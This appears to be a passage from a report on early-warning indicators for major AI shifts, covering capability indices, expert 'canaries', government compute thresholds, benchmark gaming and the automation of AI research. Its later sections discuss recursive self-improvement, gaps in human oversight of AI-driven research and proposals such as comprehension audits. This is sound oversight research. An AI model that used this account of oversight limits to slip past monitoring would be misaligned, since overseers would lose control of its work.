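On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8% and the best fine-tuned systems scored 89.0%. If SuperGLUE had a slope of 1, the formula would put GPT-3 about 1.2 units behind them, or two years of progress at the recent rate. On LAMBADA, where a model guesses the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with examples in the prompt, against an earlier record of 68.0%. The same slope would put GPT-3 about 1.1 units ahead of that record. An index made from these two tests would have rated GPT-3 about equal to a single system that held both earlier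 records, so it would have stayed almost flat during the shift to large language models.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are a more recent test of the index. OpenAI released its first in September 2024. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made that month from the existing trend would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. In hindsight, their method dates an acceleration to April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase would not have triggered their alarm, which they had set at a twofold increase.

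In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace hadn't changed. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be at most 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely with an acceleration as without one. An alarm would therefore raise a 10% prior probability of acceleration to at most about 23%. That justifies a closer look, as Ho and colleagues recommend, but not much more.

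People already draw large conclusions from such changes of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a finding from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the ECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR also used internal evidence, most of which Anthropic kept out of the published version. A steeper ECI trend can show that models are improving faster, but readers need other evidence to know whether the models are doing something new.

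METR's time horizon would probably have given no better warning in 2020. Kwa and colleagues fitted a long-run trend that begins in 2019 and shows no break in the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR could measure such early models only by writing 66 very short tasks years later.

The ECI data contain a better clue in the gaps between models' actual scores and the scores the formula predicts. Claude models score higher than their overall capability predicts on a test of software repair and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues interpret this as weak evidence that the companies are aiming at different skills. In the 2020 example, GPT-3 would have scored far below its prediction on SuperGLUE and far above it on LAMBADA. That mismatch would have been the sign of something unusual, but it is lost when the results are averaged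 into a single capability score.

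## Choosing indicators for the next change

With hindsight, it is easy to design a dashboard that would have warned of GPT-3. A design deserves more trust if it would also have raised few false alarms between 2016 and 2020, and if someone had a reason to adopt it at the time.

### The canaries method

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because bad air affected the birds first. Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), proposed looking for similar early signs of major changes in AI. They pointed out that readers of expert surveys got dates but no signs to watch for, while readers of trackers like the AI Index got many signs and no help in ranking them. Their method has three steps:

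1. Ask experts from several fields which abilities AI still lacks for the change in question.
2. Have them draw a map of these abilities, with an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would help with B.
3. Pick the abilities with the most outgoing arrows. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried their method on a distant event, the arrival of a machine that matches an average adult at the thinking that paid work requires. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 from machine learning and computer science and the rest from fields such as psychology, neuroscience and philosophy. The experts named 34 missing abilities. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the map themselves, so they presented it only as an illustration. Two abilities stood out. One was forming symbol-like representations, or breaking an input into parts that the machine can recombine. The other was flexible memory, or storing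 knowledge in a form that the machine can reuse elsewhere. In February 2021, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) added a third, reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as intentions.

GPT-3 appeared in the same year as the first map, but whether it set off either of the original canaries is hard to say. It could reuse information from its prompt, but it kept nothing afterwards, and experts could have argued for years about whether it had anything like symbols inside. GPT-3 also made visible progress on three other abilities among the 34: learning from little data, applying lessons from one field to another, and learning how to learn. None of these had enough arrows to count as a canary.

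A map from 2016 might have done worse. In 2018 the AI Index still treated parsing as a step towards answering questions, so experts would probably have drawn several arrows from parsing. BERT answered questions without a separate parsing step. The method relies on abilities arriving in sequence, but pretraining improved many of them at once.

It looks more promising for narrower questions. In a second example, Cremer and Whittlestone imagine asking people who run online political campaigns what limits their ability to manipulate voters. If the answer is that people stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot, language experts would then map the abilities a more convincing bot needs. A similar exercise with teachers or call-centre managers in 2018 would at least have given a reason to measure conversation, which the AI Index's "What's Missing?" pages did not give.

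Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had suggested canaries, or early warning signs, for human-level AI without drawing a map. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* lists them as programs that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and conversation systems that can handle complex queries. ChatGPT itself roughly met the last of these, so that canary would have given no advance warning of ChatGPT.

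### Monitoring by governments

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should do much of this work themselves. They wrote that face recognition and faked videos had surprised governments, although researchers had worked on the underlying technology in public for over a decade. Convening experts after each surprise was too slow, they argued, whereas a permanent team could track research, deployed systems and inputs such as computing power, and advise other departments. They also noted that private trackers can be short-lived, as later happened with Papers with Code.

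They recommended starting with small projects that a department had asked for, because a measurement office could easily produce figures that nobody uses. They predicted that without such monitoring, companies would keep surprising policymakers, who would then write hurried laws, and industry would fund measurements that suited its interests.

Two of their suggested measures can be tested on the events of 2020. They named SuperGLUE for monitoring progress in language, but the best SuperGLUE score did not change from January to December. They also suggested watching who uses large amounts of computing power, since a language model's potential for benefit and harm grows with it. An office that investigated every training run above 1,000 petaflop/s-days would have found GPT-3. It would also have investigated AlphaGo Zero in 2017, a false alarm for anyone interested in language. With a limit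 of ten times AlphaGo Zero's compute, it would have missed GPT-3.

Governments have since adopted limits of this kind. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. GPT-3 took about a thirtieth of that amount to train, so it would have fallen below the EU's limit. Governments chose these numbers after GPT-4, with models of that size in mind.

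The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, which goes further than Whittlestone and Clark proposed. They expected governments to examine what any customer could buy and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' information.

### Four rules and the record of 2016 to 2020

The failures of the early dashboards suggest four rules for a better one:

1. Record how much task-specific training each score needed.
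2. Count the tasks that one model can do without such training.
3. Keep tests that every system fails.
4. Plot scores against the size of the model or its training compute, as well as the date.

To test the rule about recording training, suppose an editor had raised an alarm whenever a system with no labelled examples scored at least half as much as the best trained system. GPT-2 would have set off the alarm in February 2019, 15 months before GPT-3, because its score of 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, is 61% of the best score from 2020. But systems that could only translate would already have set it off twice. In November 2016, Google announced one that could translate between Japanese and Korean without having trained on that pair of languages. From late 2017, other researchers built systems that learned to translate with no paired sentences at all.

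Counting the tasks each system passes would have removed both false alarms, because a translation program scores one however well it translates. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on predicting the last word of a passage, answering questions in conversation, translating, summarising and recalling facts. By the same half-way standard, it passed the first two and failed at translating and recalling facts. On summarising, GPT-2 scored more than half as much as the best system, but so did three sentences picked at random, so a pass should also require beating a trivial method by a clear margin. With that requirement, GPT-2 passes two of the five tasks, and GPT-3 would have passed at least four.

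An alarm set at two tasks would therefore have given 15 months' warning of prompting, but one set at three would have given none, and nobody in 2018 had grounds for choosing two. The indicator also needs the words "without such training" to prevent false alarms. In June 2017, Google researchers trained one network on eight data sets covering photographs, speech, parsing and translation. If the count had included tasks the network was trained on, it would have wrongly signaled the arrival of general-purpose AI.

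Tests that every system fails would have given poor warning in these years. Three-digit addition would have detected the change, since smaller language models failed it and GPT-3 got 80% right, but it would have given no advance notice of prompting, because the score jumped in the same paper that introduced GPT-3. False alarms would have been frequent. The AI Index's list of human-level milestones has 13 entries for 2016 to 2019, all from systems built for one task. Sponsors also lose interest in tests that nobody passes. Amazon ran a contest from 2015 to 2017 for robots that pick items from shelves, then dropped it because, as Whittlestone and Clark understood it, progress had disappointed the company.

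Plotting performance against scale would have given a useful but ambiguous picture. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, the gain per doubling of parameters fell from 6.1 points to 4.0 and then 3.2 with each step up in GPT-2's size. A forecaster in 2019 could have extended the last rate and predicted 85% for a model as large as GPT-3, or expected the gains to run out soon and predicted little more than the 63% of the largest GPT-2. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples, so both predictions would have been wrong by about ten points. Plotting against scale would also have drawn attention to several fields, because Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that image recognition, speech recognition and translation improved predictably with more data too.

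| Rule | First alarm about prompting | False alarms, 2016–2020 | Reason to adopt it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record task-specific training | February 2019 | At least two, both in translation | EFF listed learning from one example as a problem in 2017 |
| Count tasks done without it | February 2019 or May 2020, depending on the pass mark | Probably none | EFF listed solving diverse problems in 2017 |
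| Keep tests that all systems fail | May 2020 | Up to 13 | The 2019 AI Index asked how to measure tasks without progress |
| Plot against scale | February 2019, if the reader was an optimist | Images, speech and translation | Baidu's scaling results of December 2017 |

Plotting against scale depends most on hindsight. In 2018, an editor could have plotted against the number of parameters, the amount of data, the number of layers or the hours of practice at a game. Parameters look like the obvious choice now because GPT-3 was a larger GPT-2. Recording training and counting tasks depend less on hindsight, since EFF's staff had already identified both abilities as important. But the thresholds that make these two rules look good come from knowing what happened.

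A later change is a fairer test of the rules, because they weren't based on it. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning model. By then nearly all leading models worked from prompts and could do many tasks, so neither the training record nor the task count would have shown anything new. A plot against model size would also have missed the change, because the improvement came from more computation per answer. Only the results on tests that every system had failed would have shown it. When Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath problems in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of them. The next month, OpenAI reported about 25% for its reasoning model o3. That alarm would have come three months after the first reasoning model.

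### Setting the alarm threshold

How many false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Let M be the cost of a change that finds someone unprepared, F the cost of preparing for a change that never comes, and p the probability that it comes. Suppose that preparing averts M completely and wastes nothing if the change does come, because somebody would have had to do the work anyway. Waiting then has an expected cost of pM and preparing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, so preparing is worthwhile when

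p > F / (F + M)

If missing a change is nine times as bad as responding needlessly, M is 9F and the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Someone who acts every time the probability is exactly 10% will respond needlessly nine times out of ten, but the decisions will still be sensible.

If preparation averts only a share s of the loss, sM replaces M in the formula and the threshold rises. With s at one third, the threshold is 25%. The threshold is lower for less burdensome responses. If the burden of having one teacher spend a week with a new language model is 1/199 of the loss from being unprepared, a school should do it at a probability of 0.5%. The same school might wait for 25% before rewriting its examinations. A dashboard therefore needs several thresholds, each tied to a particular action.

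A school official in early 2019 might have given prompting a 3% chance of becoming useful and used the 10% threshold. If the GPT-2 announcement was twice as likely in a world where prompting would become useful as in one where it would not, the official's estimate would have risen to 5.8%, which is too low to act on. If it was five times as likely, the estimate would have risen to 13.4%, which is high enough. The official would still have had to judge how much more likely the announcement was if prompting was going to become useful.

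Cremer and Whittlestone also favour a low threshold for what counts as a canary, since they would rather overspend a little on monitoring than miss a major change. This is reasonable as long as an alarm leads only to closer monitoring. When false alarms lead to expensive measures, people also stop listening to alarms, and F should include that harm.

### Gaming and unreleased models

Publishing an indicator gives people a reason to influence it. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to rank deployed AI systems, partly so that companies would compete to improve them. Competition on a trait like fairness could do a lot of good. But it also makes the ranking less reliable, because some companies will prepare for the test without improving much at anything else. Companies can also have a reason to look weaker than they are. If a law applies above 10²⁵ operations, a developer may stay just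 below that threshold to avoid it.

One remedy is to test each model on a public set of questions and a fresh private set of the same difficulty. If a model scores 80% on the first and 65% on the second, the 15-point gap is a rough measure of how far it has been tuned to the public questions. Another remedy is to prefer figures that are hard to fake, such as audited spending.

Outsiders cannot test a model they do not know about. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT and seven months before it released GPT-4, so even a perfect public dashboard would have been out of date when ChatGPT appeared. This delay between training and release matters more now that companies use their strongest models in their own research. METR's latest update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers the abilities most relevant to AI research, but only in public models.

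OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a recent example. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The report came out 30 days later, on 6 September. It also shows how a narrow indicator could mislead an outsider. In the week after the restriction, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%. An inspector watching only Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, but the total hardly changed because other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

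Some access to company data is therefore necessary, although Whittlestone and Clark are reluctant to ask for it. A California law from September 2025 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. Officials can receive these summaries before a model is released, but the public still has to trust that somebody competent reads them.

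### Automation of AI research

AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and some people expect this to cause the next major change. If each generation of AI improves the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, progress could speed up greatly.

In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as long as the staff worked. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

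OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up of 18 November with the same main title, estimates how often agents finished without any intervention.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

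Agents' success also depended on the kind of work: they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users ran up bills of $23,000 a day and that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

Part of the rise could come from a change in the mix of tasks. If agents get equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, with the success rates above, their overall rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 80% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 68%, although the agents are no better at either. OpenAI's September report describes a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring. A fixed set of tasks, repeated every quarter, would separate changes in the mix from improvements in the agents.

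The figures are public and concern the right subject, but they meet the last condition of the test for a warning less well, because agents would probably have improved at tasks of a few hours whether or not they were about to take over research as a whole. If agents do half the work instantly and people do the rest at the old speed, research goes only twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, unless computing power runs short. OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks. A rise in the agents' share of planning, which is still minimal, would be stronger evidence than another rise in their share of monitoring.

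*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how it splits its spending between people and computing. It also proposes tracking the "oversight gap", which is how far human oversight of the research falls short of what is needed. No single measure is reliable, so the paper recommends reading the measures together. For example, it would be worrying if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. The paper suggests that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

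These proposals still lack thresholds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody has said what value of such a measure would indicate too much risk, and that the companies it discusses have not committed to limits. It also notes that defect rates are lagging indicators. It proposes making further development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. A company could agree to that condition in advance, but it would need a test of understanding that staff could not pass by memorising answers.

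In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but the drugs then spend years in clinical trials. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it, but they object that most tests of it use tasks with easily checked answers. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, which would make it a good example of a test worth keeping even while every system fails it.

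Their view also implies that a dashboard should track adoption, but adoption figures have a mixed record. In March 2021, OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, which was a useful sign 20 months before ChatGPT. But Amazon had sold over 100 million devices with its voice assistant Alexa by January 2019, and a reader who relied on adoption figures would have expected the change to come from voice assistants.

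How much organisations slow the adoption of AI depends on which ones have to change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. Individuals adopted ChatGPT much faster because they did not need approval from a hospital or regulator. AI companies are also quick to adopt their own tools. The median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of agents in January 2026 but was using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. Slow adoption outside AI companies may therefore give hospitals and schools time to prepare, but it is weak evidence that research inside those companies will stay slow.
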